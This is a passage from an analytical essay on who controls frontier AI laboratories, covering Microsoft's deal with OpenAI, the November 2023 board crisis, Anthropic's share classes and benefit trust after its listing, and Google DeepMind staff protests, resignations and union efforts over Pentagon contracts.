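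Those two worries conflict, because relying less on OpenAI would mean giving Suleyman more chips, while spending less on data centres would mean giving him fewer. Nadella can't satisfy both, so he has considerable discretion even though investors could remove him. They also re-elected him by a huge majority in December 2025, when Copilot was already struggling.

The boards' influence is harder to judge because they could have pressed for these changes in private. Reid Hoffman, who had once pledged $1 billion to help DeepMind leave Google, sat on Microsoft's board and had co-founded Inflection. These ties may have helped introduce Suleyman to Microsoft, but they don't show that the board chose the company's AI strategy.

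### Do these chief executives turn to products sooner?

Microsoft, Amazon and Apple don't appear to have moved research towards products earlier than Meta or Google, which suggests that their chief executives' dependence on dispersed shareholders did not add much pressure for quick results. Microsoft put an OpenAI model into its search engine in February 2023, the same month Zuckerberg created a product group for generative AI. Pichai merged Google's laboratories that April, and Jassy set up Prasad's group the same year. All four companies were reacting to ChatGPT. Apple, which has no controlling shareholder, was the slowest.

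Founders weren't more patient with failure either. Zuckerberg replaced the leadership of Meta's AI work within about three months of Llama 4's release. Cook took Siri from Giannandrea soon after its delay became public, but waited almost nine months to replace him as head of AI. Suleyman's job even moved away from products. He started with Copilot and ended up with only the models.

The companies differ more clearly in how they respond when their own models are weak. Nadella, Jassy and Cook all used another company's model in a flagship product. Zuckerberg hired a new team and spent heavily on chips so that Meta could build its own, and Musk decided to rebuild xAI. An outside supplier changes the research leader's bargaining position more than a missed deadline does. In Aghion and Tirole's theory, an uninformed boss can only approve the specialist's project or do nothing, but if the boss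 can also buy a good AI model, the specialist's project has to be better than that option.

Voting control may not explain this difference. Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019 and then accepted a contract that kept it from building rival models. Apple earns most of its money from devices and can sell them with another company's AI inside. Alphabet, which its founders control, sells Claude to its cloud customers, much as Amazon does. There are too few companies to separate the effect of voting control from the effect of each company's business.

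A chief executive may also come to regret buying models from outside. Apple's supplier makes a rival phone system, and both of Microsoft's suppliers sell AI assistants that compete with Copilot. If a supplier raised its price or kept its best model for itself, the in-house laboratory and the person running it would become much more valuable to the company. Suleyman's stated aim of self-sufficiency makes most sense as protection against that. But a fallback doesn't have to be at the frontier, and the head of a laboratory kept mainly for that purpose will find it hard to argue for the largest share of the chips.

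## Investors with large stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic

Microsoft has been one of OpenAI's main backers since 2019, and Amazon and Google together own more than a quarter of Anthropic. None of the three can elect a director at the laboratory it backed, but their contracts give them models to sell, customers for their data centres and a share of any gains. Like Meta's non-voting stake in Scale AI, these investments avoid most of the regulatory trouble of an acquisition.

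### Microsoft's bargain with OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a subsidiary that could pay investors a limited profit, and Microsoft invested $1 billion. By 2023 Microsoft had committed about $13 billion, but it had no seat on the nonprofit's board, whose directors had to put the nonprofit's mission ahead of investors' returns.

Microsoft got a share of OpenAI's revenue, the business of supplying its computing power, and a licence to use its technology. The licence was probably worth the most. In November 2023 Satya Nadella told an interviewer that Microsoft could carry on if OpenAI disappeared, because "we are below them, above them, around them".

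Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology excluded artificial general intelligence, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had built it. In principle, a handful of directors with no money at stake could deny Microsoft the most valuable technology it had paid for.

### Five days in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The four were Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and three directors from outside the company. The other two directors were Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. The board had the right to dismiss him. Microsoft learned of the decision only shortly before the public did.

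Nadella then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research team at Microsoft, which also promised jobs to any OpenAI employee who wanted to follow. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Late on 21 November OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new three-member board that included only one of the old directors.

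Sutskever sat on OpenAI's board and could vote to dismiss its chief executive. No research leader at Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon or Apple has such a vote. He used his to help remove Sam Altman in November 2023, but Altman was reinstated within days.

Sutskever's sworn deposition of October 2025, taken for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, explains some of what went wrong. He had thought about removing Altman for at least a year, and had waited until Altman's allies no longer had a majority on the board. He wrote the outside directors a 52-page memo about Altman's conduct. He testified that he hadn't expected employees to cheer Altman's removal, but hadn't expected them to feel strongly either way. The directors had prepared a case against Altman but had apparently given little thought to whether anyone would follow them.

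Hart and Moore's theory helps explain why the threat to leave worked at OpenAI and not at DeepMind. DeepMind's founders would have left their code and chips behind, whereas OpenAI's staff could have gone to a company that already had the chips and a licence to the technology. The staff also had money at stake, since they were about to sell some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

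Microsoft's offer was only part of the cause. Altman was negotiating his return before Nadella announced the offer, and the directors lost support by refusing to explain themselves. They might have kept more of the staff's support if they had published their evidence on the first day.

Text messages used as exhibits in Musk's case show Altman and Microsoft executives discussing candidates for the new board while the old one was still in office. Microsoft later got a non-voting observer seat on the board, which it gave up in July 2024 while competition regulators were examining the partnership.

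### Musk's case against OpenAI

Musk was OpenAI's most important early donor, giving about $38 million. In 2017 he wanted majority ownership and control of a proposed for-profit company. Brockman and Sutskever objected in an email that this could leave one man in sole control of AGI. Musk left the board in early 2018, and OpenAI had to find another source of money. Refusing Musk's terms made OpenAI's leaders more dependent on their next funder, Microsoft.

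In 2024 Musk sued, alleging that Altman and Brockman had betrayed the charity he had donated to and that Microsoft had helped them. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026. In May the jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted the finding, so the court never decided whether OpenAI's shift toward profit broke a promise to its donors.

In a 2022 email that became evidence at the trial, Nadella wrote that he didn't want Microsoft to become IBM and OpenAI to become Microsoft. IBM had let Microsoft supply the operating system for its personal computer in the early 1980s, and Microsoft went on to dominate the market.

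### How the AGI clause disappeared

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its commercial arm became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. Microsoft got a stake of about 27%, then worth about $135 billion, and the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, got about 26%. New investors have since diluted both stakes. The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them, but almost the same people sit on both boards, so the Foundation and the company are less separate than the formal structure suggests.

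| Term | Before October 2025 | From October 2025 | From April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models | Excluded AGI | To 2032, AGI included | To 2032, no longer exclusive |
| Who decides that OpenAI has reached AGI | OpenAI's board | OpenAI, if an independent panel agrees | No effect on payments |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | A share of revenue | A share of revenue until the panel confirms AGI | The same share to 2030, up to a fixed total |
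| Where OpenAI can sell its models | Mainly through Microsoft's cloud | Some products through any cloud | Any cloud |

Because of the panel, OpenAI's board could no longer cut off Microsoft on its own. In February 2026 the two companies said in a joint statement that the AGI definition and process hadn't changed. Two months later they announced that the payments would continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison (2026), who traced the AGI clause's history, took this to mean that the clause no longer applied. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* also reported that the clause was gone.

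Google had likewise promised DeepMind's founders a say over AGI. Both laboratories' rights were gone or useless before anyone had built it. But OpenAI at least got something in return, as Microsoft gave up its exclusive licence and, with it, most of its power to keep OpenAI's models off rival clouds.

Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI planned to buy two gigawatts of capacity on Amazon's Trainium chips, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that analyses Microsoft's business. Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the deal but never went to court. OpenAI thus prevailed over Microsoft, one of its largest shareholders, on which company to sell through and whose chips to use. The head of a corporate division could hardly do the same against the parent company.

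### Who has the votes at Anthropic

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic priced its first public share offering at $83 a share on 18 November 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). The offering raised $81.3 billion. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) called it a record.

Anthropic's shares come in five classes, three of which carry no economic rights. The table draws on the company's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed the day before the pricing, and on press accounts of that filing.

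| Holder | Economic stake | General votes | Directors it elects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven co-founders | Roughly 10% together | At least 50.1% | Three of seven |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | None | Four of seven |
| Amazon | 14.7% | None | None |
| Google | 13.7% | None | None |
| Other holders of ordinary shares | Most of the rest | Up to 49.9% | None in practice |

The Amazon and Google figures are projections from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). Anthropic then sold 155 million more shares than the filing assumed, so the final stakes are probably a little smaller. Each stake was worth about $200 billion at the offering price. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that one of Amazon's contracts caps its stake at 12%. That is below the projected 14.7%, so either the cap uses a different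 measure or the companies have changed it.

Amazon and Google hold Class N shares, which carry voting rights only where the law requires them. If either company sells its shares to an unaffiliated buyer, they generally become ordinary Class A shares with one vote each.

Before the listing, outside investors had one board seat, held by Yasmin Razavi of the venture capital firm Spark Capital. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), preferred investors elected her, common shareholders elected two directors and the trust elected four. The founders' votes now decide the election of all three directors whom the trust doesn't choose.

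Those votes come from a single Class F share, which always carries 50.1% of the vote however many other shares Anthropic issues. The Anthropic founders therefore can't lose their majority by selling shares, as Page and Brin could at Alphabet. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and that doing so wouldn't reduce the group's votes.

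But no founder controls these votes alone. Unless a majority of the seven agree, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes. The share lapses once the company that holds it has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, needs at least three of the other founders to carry a shareholder vote, and neither he nor the other founders elect most of the board he answers to. On paper, that makes him easier to dismiss than Musk or Zuckerberg.

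### The trust that elects the majority

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company created the trust because a public benefit corporation's directors may consider the public's interests but aren't accountable to the public. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes how the trust makes directors accountable to its trustees, who use a special class of shares to elect a growing number of directors. The trustees have no financial interest in the company and choose their own successors.

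One of the five trustee seats is vacant. Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs the trustees. The others are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke; and physicist Christopher Stubbs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks this looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. If he is right, the trustees will have trouble judging a dispute about a dangerous model and may have to rely on the executives they are supposed to check.

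Accounts differ on how much power the trust has. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German, says the trust can stop company decisions. But *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that Anthropic's filing rules out any trust authority over daily management or strategy. The trustees can advise the company and choose directors. To block a release, they would need directors willing to block it, or would have to find new ones.

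One of the trust's four seats, held by a "designated" director, is subject to a further check. When the trust elects this director or removes them without cause, the board's nominating committee can refuse and put the question to Anthropic's employees, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026). The founders elect three directors, so a fourth seat would give them a majority. This is probably why Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

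Critics used to worry more about investors. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that stockholders could apparently override or abolish the trust and that Anthropic hadn't published the details. In June, Fortune (2026) described a paper that preferred Anthropic's structure to OpenAI's but noted that a supermajority of investors could end the trust. loops found no such power in the company's charter and inferred that it must be in the trust agreement, which was then private. Anthropic filed that agreement with its prospectus in October. If the supermajority counts general votes, investors now can't reach that threshold without the founders.

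The trust's powers are mostly untested. It has appointed directors, but there is no public case of it removing one or of its directors overruling Amodei. By Rosenbacke and colleagues' standard, Anthropic therefore has a named decision owner but no demonstrated way to stop a decision.

### Who can withhold the chips

By November, Anthropic had $895.4 billion of computing commitments (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). That is about thirteen years of revenue at its third-quarter rate of $17 billion a quarter, so Anthropic has to keep growing very fast or keep raising money.

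A supplier with a signed contract can't lawfully switch off the chips because it dislikes a decision about a model. Its influence comes from what the contract leaves open, such as the next order or how hard it works to deliver on time. Some contracts are also easy to end. SpaceX told investors before its listing that either side could end its computing deal with Anthropic on 90 days' notice. A data centre takes longer than that to build, so Musk could do real damage to a rival by using the clause, though SpaceX would lose the income.

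Running short of computing capacity is expensive. Anthropic spent about $5 billion on short-term computing in the third quarter and had an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter.

The suppliers also lend to Anthropic and buy its shares, on terms tied to the computing.

- Google committed up to $40 billion in April 2026, as Fortune (2026) reported, with $30 billion of it dependent on milestones. Rijo reports that Google can tie that money to revenue targets.
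- Amazon offers a credit facility that opens as it delivers computing and closes thirty months after the listing, according to Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.
- Broadcom, which leases chips to Anthropic, agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes in place of rent. The notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic draws on them during what the contract calls a breach period.

Revenue targets are the most worrying of these for anyone who wants a laboratory to be able to slow down. If Anthropic delayed a model on safety grounds, it could miss the sales it needs to receive Google's money. The targets could therefore put pressure on Anthropic to release the model even if nobody at Google asked it to.

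Each supplier has less leverage over a laboratory that has several. If four companies each provided a quarter of a laboratory's computing, one that withdrew would take only that quarter, and the other three would want the extra business. DeepMind, by contrast, can't go to Amazon when Google gives its chips to someone else. But having several suppliers protects a laboratory only partly, because different chips need different software, and in a general shortage no supplier has spare capacity.

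The same companies also sell Anthropic's models. Cloud marketplaces brought in about 44% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and Anthropic says Amazon, Google and Microsoft are simultaneously its "investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". A cloud company could promote its own models instead, but it would lose fees and lower the value of its stake. This is a reason to expect restraint from Amazon and Google, but less from Microsoft, whose stake is much smaller.

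### Is this more freedom than a unit head has?

| Fact | OpenAI, November 2023 | Anthropic since its listing |
|---|---|---|
| Who held the votes | The nonprofit's six directors | The founders have most general votes; the trust elects most directors |
| Whom the research leader reported to | Sutskever reported to Altman, but could vote on Altman's job | Amodei, a researcher himself, answers to the board |
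| Who controlled computing and money | Microsoft supplied most of both | Several suppliers and investors; Anthropic decides how to use what it has bought |
| The disagreement | Whether Altman should stay | None with investors is public |
| Who prevailed | Altman | – |

Amodei can decide what to train, choose a supplier and sign the contract. Amazon and Google can't make his deputies report to a second boss, as Pichai did with Hassabis's deputies, even though the two companies' combined economic stake is nearly three times that of Anthropic's seven founders together.

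Only the people at the top of the laboratory have this freedom. A research head below Altman or Amodei is in as weak a position as one at Meta or Microsoft. Sutskever was the exception while he sat on OpenAI's board. He lost his seat when Altman came back, and he left the company in May 2024.

A laboratory that needs hundreds of billions of dollars may do what its funders want, whoever appoints its board, and OpenAI's history is good evidence of this. The Japanese investor SoftBank led a $40 billion funding round for OpenAI in March 2025 and kept the right to cut its contribution if the company didn't restructure by the end of the year. An expert quoted in Fortune said that if OpenAI's structure hurt a share sale, a request from the company to loosen the 2025 agreement "wouldn't surprise me." Anthropic's founders also have reason to care about revenue without any instruction from Google,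 since they are spending money they haven't yet earned.

Supporters of separate laboratories reply that having their own board and charter at least makes it possible to refuse an investor. OpenAI's leaders refused Musk in 2017 and went ahead with Amazon over Microsoft's objection in 2026. Neither refusal had much to do with safety, and the one time a board acted against its largest investor's wishes over how the laboratory was run, it lost within five days. The argument is therefore weaker than its supporters would like. Still, a division of a larger company can't refuse its parent at all. Its head can argue or resign, but the parent keeps the models either way.

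A charter can also give outsiders influence over a company. In 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI dropped the part of a plan that would have ended its nonprofit's control of the business. The attorneys general supervise charities in their states, and they could intervene because OpenAI had made its promises as a charity.

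## What researchers can do without votes: resign, protest and organise

Researchers can't outvote a founder or dismiss a chief executive, but they can refuse to work for one. The threat matters because few people know how to train a frontier model and rivals are eager to hire them. Steinhorn (2026) writes in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, a newsletter article sympathetic to the laboratory's union, that DeepMind hasn't had layoffs in years and worries a lot about losing people.

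Google's military work is the best test of researchers' power without votes because employees have organised against it twice. They changed the company's policy in 2018 but have not done so in 2026 so far.

### How much a threat to leave is worth

A few people hold most of the bargaining power. In *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), Alex Turner, a former safety researcher there, judged that Google wouldn't care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit, but might care if ten people who were very hard to replace did, or even one.

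He preferred one because large groups break up easily. Suppose a joint threat works only if everybody holds firm, and each person has an 80% chance of doing so. One person then succeeds 80% of the time, but ten people succeed only about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). A company can improve its odds by offering a few of them large bonuses to stay. OpenAI's staff did hold together in 2023, but they already had job offers from Microsoft and didn't need every colleague to join.

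Several things make leaving harder:

- **Non-compete terms.** California law voids nearly all of them, but British courts enforce reasonable ones. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that DeepMind kept some British staff from joining rivals for up to a year, on full pay.
- **Unvested shares.** A researcher whose $4 million stock award vests evenly over four years gives up $3 million by leaving after one. A rival can make up the loss, but nobody compensates a person who resigns in protest without a new job.
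- **Computing.** Researchers can't take chips with them, so most have to join another large developer or, like Yann LeCun, find investors.

DeepMind's researchers also sign a contract that bars them for life from disparaging the company. In *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, Wilkins (2026) reported growing frustration in London with such terms. Steinhorn writes that the company is now considering amending the terms retroactively, after a former employee published her contract.

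### The weapons pledge

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against the company's part in it, and Google did not renew the contract (The Next Web, *In 2018, 4,000 Google employees killed a Pentagon contract*). Google then published AI principles that ruled out weapons and any surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". It also dropped its bid for a $10 billion military contract that year.

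Demis Hassabis, Google's Jeff Dean and DeepMind signed a public pledge against lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human control. They promised not to take part in or support the development or use of such weapons.

The protesters had won a policy, but Google could rewrite it without asking them. On 4 February 2025 it removed the bans on weapons and surveillance, in an announcement that Hassabis co-wrote. According to Turner, Hassabis later told staff that the principles had not changed, and the company now asks whether a project's benefits substantially outweigh its harms. Replacing the bans with this test is a real change, because a company can decide that the benefits of almost any contract outweigh the harms.

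### The Pentagon agreement

In January 2026 the Pentagon gave its AI contractors 180 days to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. OpenAI and xAI accepted similar terms.

Google amended an existing contract on 27 April to allow its AI in classified military work, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The agreement states that the technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Lawyers quoted in Nolan's *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026) said this wording doesn't bind the Pentagon. One added that Google must remove technical safeguards that stop the government from doing something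 lawful.

More than 580 Google employees signed a letter asking Sundar Pichai to refuse classified work. They included over 20 directors and vice presidents, according to The Next Web's *Google's AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*. The signatories argued that Google can't monitor its models on networks with no outside connection. Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) first reported the letter on the day Google signed the deal. A week later, the letter had about 1,000 names, and Google had told staff that it "proudly" works with the US military.

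The letter doesn't show how many of Google's researchers opposed the deal. People with strong views are more likely to sign, while others may agree but fear for their jobs. Some employees hadn't heard of the negotiations, because Google never announced them internally. Signing also didn't always mean full agreement, since Turner signed although he thought a ban on all classified contracts was the wrong line to draw.

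Surveys can reach people who don't sign letters. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang et al., 2021) is based on 524 survey responses from researchers who published at leading AI conferences, a response rate of 17%. Respondents overwhelmingly opposed researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons but objected much less to work on military logistics. The survey measured opinions, and no public survey seems to have measured how often AI researchers change an employer's decision.

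### One researcher's campaign

In January 2026 Turner opposed Google's work for US immigration agencies, and he soon moved on to the Pentagon negotiations. He thought Dean, then Google's chief scientist and a leader of Gemini, could stop a deal by threatening to quit. About 250 colleagues signed a petition asking Dean to act. In March Dean signed a court brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon, as did Turner and other DeepMind staff.

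Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal for contract limits and a review body of seven people, two of them from Google's cloud division. The chief scientist would choose the members. Pichai could overrule the body's decisions, but AI staff would learn of it from a yearly report. When Turner suggested over lunch that Dean lead such a body, Dean didn't take up the idea. On 1 April Turner sent the proposal to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. Turner sent it to them and offered to fly to London to answer questions, but he never got an evaluation. After Google signed, he resigned without another job.

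The campaign may have had some effect on the Pentagon. The New York Times reported in March that some officials hesitated to rely on Google because of the 2018 protest, and that Google employees' signatures on the court brief added to their concern. But Google could remove that concern by showing that it would ignore its staff.

Turner infers from the weak contract that Dean never threatened to leave. He could be right, but he couldn't know what Dean or Hassabis told Pichai in private. Either man might have objected and lost, or won a concession on some other project. Turner himself notes that Google stopped bidding for a drone contract, apparently after an ethics review.

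### Why 2018 worked and 2026 didn't

| | 2018 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures | About 4,000 | More than 580, later about 1,000 |
| Approximate share of Alphabet's staff | 4.7% | 0.5% |
| Position of rivals | No common terms | Most accepted "any lawful use" |
| Risk of refusing | Losing a contract | Being designated a supply-chain risk |
| Result | Google let the contract lapse and adopted a weapons pledge | Google signed and kept the agreement |

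A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had made workers more cautious. She also said that Google had closed internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made organising harder. Both changes probably matter, but they can't fully explain the small number of signatures, because Google's employees could still organise on a large scale when they knew about an issue and it affected them directly. In July 2026 more than 4,500 of them signed a petition for protection against layoffs, according to TechSpot's *Over 4,500 Google workers demand layoff protections* (2026).

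Refusing also cost Google much less in 2018 than it would have in 2026. Press reports in 2018 valued its share of the Maven contract at as little as $9 million, though Google hoped for more. In 2026, the Pentagon had just ordered the armed forces and their contractors to stop using Anthropic's products, and Google had more to lose because it sells far more to the government than Anthropic did.

A company under government pressure can still make some concessions. OpenAI was also dealing with the Pentagon when it faced a backlash from its staff, and at least one senior employee resigned. Sam Altman apologised for a deal that looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. OpenAI's customers had also boycotted ChatGPT, whereas Google's deal attracted less attention. Staff protest seems to work better when customers join in, or when the company loses little by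 giving way.

### The London union

DeepMind's London employees are now trying to unionize to gain power that doesn't depend on a few star researchers. They want Google to end military uses of its AI, restore its pledge not to use AI for weapons, create an independent ethics body and give them the right to refuse projects on ethical grounds. Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, described the drive as a bid for the first union at a frontier laboratory.

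The 98% vote reported in May was only among DeepMind employees who already belonged to the Communication Workers Union, according to the union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). The Communication Workers Union and another union, Unite, asked Google to recognise them. Google declined but offered talks through Acas, Britain's public conciliation service (Morningstar's *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*). The two sides then disagreed over which employees union recognition would cover.

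As of early December 2026, Google hasn't recognised the union. Steinhorn wrote on 1 December that about 1,200 London employees would vote soon, but gave no date.

The law has made it easier for unions to win recognition. Under the government's guidance *Statutory Recognition*, which covers applications from 30 October 2026, at least 10% of the workers concerned must belong to the union, and the union must then win a majority of those who vote. If half of the 1,200 workers took part, 301 votes would be enough. Previously the union would also have needed support from 40% of the whole group, or 480 people.

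Winning recognition wouldn't give the union a say over the Pentagon contract. Statutory recognition covers bargaining over pay, hours and holidays, so Google appears to be right that it needn't negotiate over customers or technologies, though it could agree to. British law also protects strikes only over matters such as pay, working conditions and the allocation of work, so a strike aimed purely at a military customer might not qualify. The people who run Gemini increasingly work in California, outside the group that would vote.

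A rival union could complicate efforts to win recognition. *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) reports that Google has agreed to let Prospect recruit at its British offices, including King's Cross in London. If competing unions applied to represent overlapping groups and each had 10% membership, the tribunal that handles recognition would have to reject them all.

### What departures are evidence of

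In one week in June 2026, Noam Shazeer, a co-leader of Gemini, left Google for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-prediction system AlphaFold, left for Anthropic. Two other AlphaFold researchers, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, also went to Anthropic.

Employees gave Nolan three reasons for the wave of exits: aggressive recruiting by rivals, frustration that Google was behind, and the chance to own shares in a laboratory before it went public. The second reason is partly a disagreement over strategy, but the others are about money. The Pentagon agreement probably did not prompt Shazeer's move to OpenAI, which had signed a similar one. Jumper's move to Anthropic fits any of these motives, because Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's terms, was ahead of Google and went public five months later.

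Personal sacrifices are better evidence of a disagreement. Turner says he turned down an approach from OpenAI's safety team and was unemployed when he published his essay. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, left in October over Google's contracts with the US and Israeli militaries. Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that Liguori stopped work the day after Google announced the deal, using sick leave and holiday. She also published her employment contract.

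The reason for Dean's exit in August is less clear. Turner praised him for honouring his weapons pledge but acknowledged that no public evidence linked the pledge to his departure. Google's investment in Dean's new company also suggests that the split was not bitter.

Google has offered large retention and equity bonuses to keep people from leaving. The bonuses are a sensible answer to a rival's offer, but they don't give researchers any more control over what Google builds or whom it sells to. A wave of departures can therefore raise pay without changing the company's strategy.

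### Whether to stay or leave

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) covered the resignation, which came during a surge of public attention to AI risk. On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026).

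The case for staying is that a company can replace a worried researcher with an equally skilled one who worries less. Insiders also see dangerous results first and can sometimes change a model before its release. Hassabis makes a similar argument for having a say in decisions. Researchers who stay can also voice their concerns publicly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10% while keeping his job.

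Turner replies that Hassabis had a seat at the table when Google negotiated with the Pentagon, and the contract still contained no binding limits. People at the table have shares, friends and a self-image tied to the company, which make it harder to object. If they stay after the company crosses a line they had publicly drawn, executives learn to ignore their next warning.

Turner's criticism is strongest against people who stay without setting any condition under which they would leave. A researcher who will never leave has little to bargain with, and one who has already resigned can't threaten to do it again. Committing in advance to resign under specific conditions would keep some of the advantages of both staying and leaving, but only if the company believed the commitment and badly wanted to keep the researcher.

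Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind research scientist, instead stayed and publicly called the Pentagon contract's restrictions "meaningless weasel words". Whether many colleagues can safely do the same depends partly on how far Google narrows the lifelong ban on disparagement.
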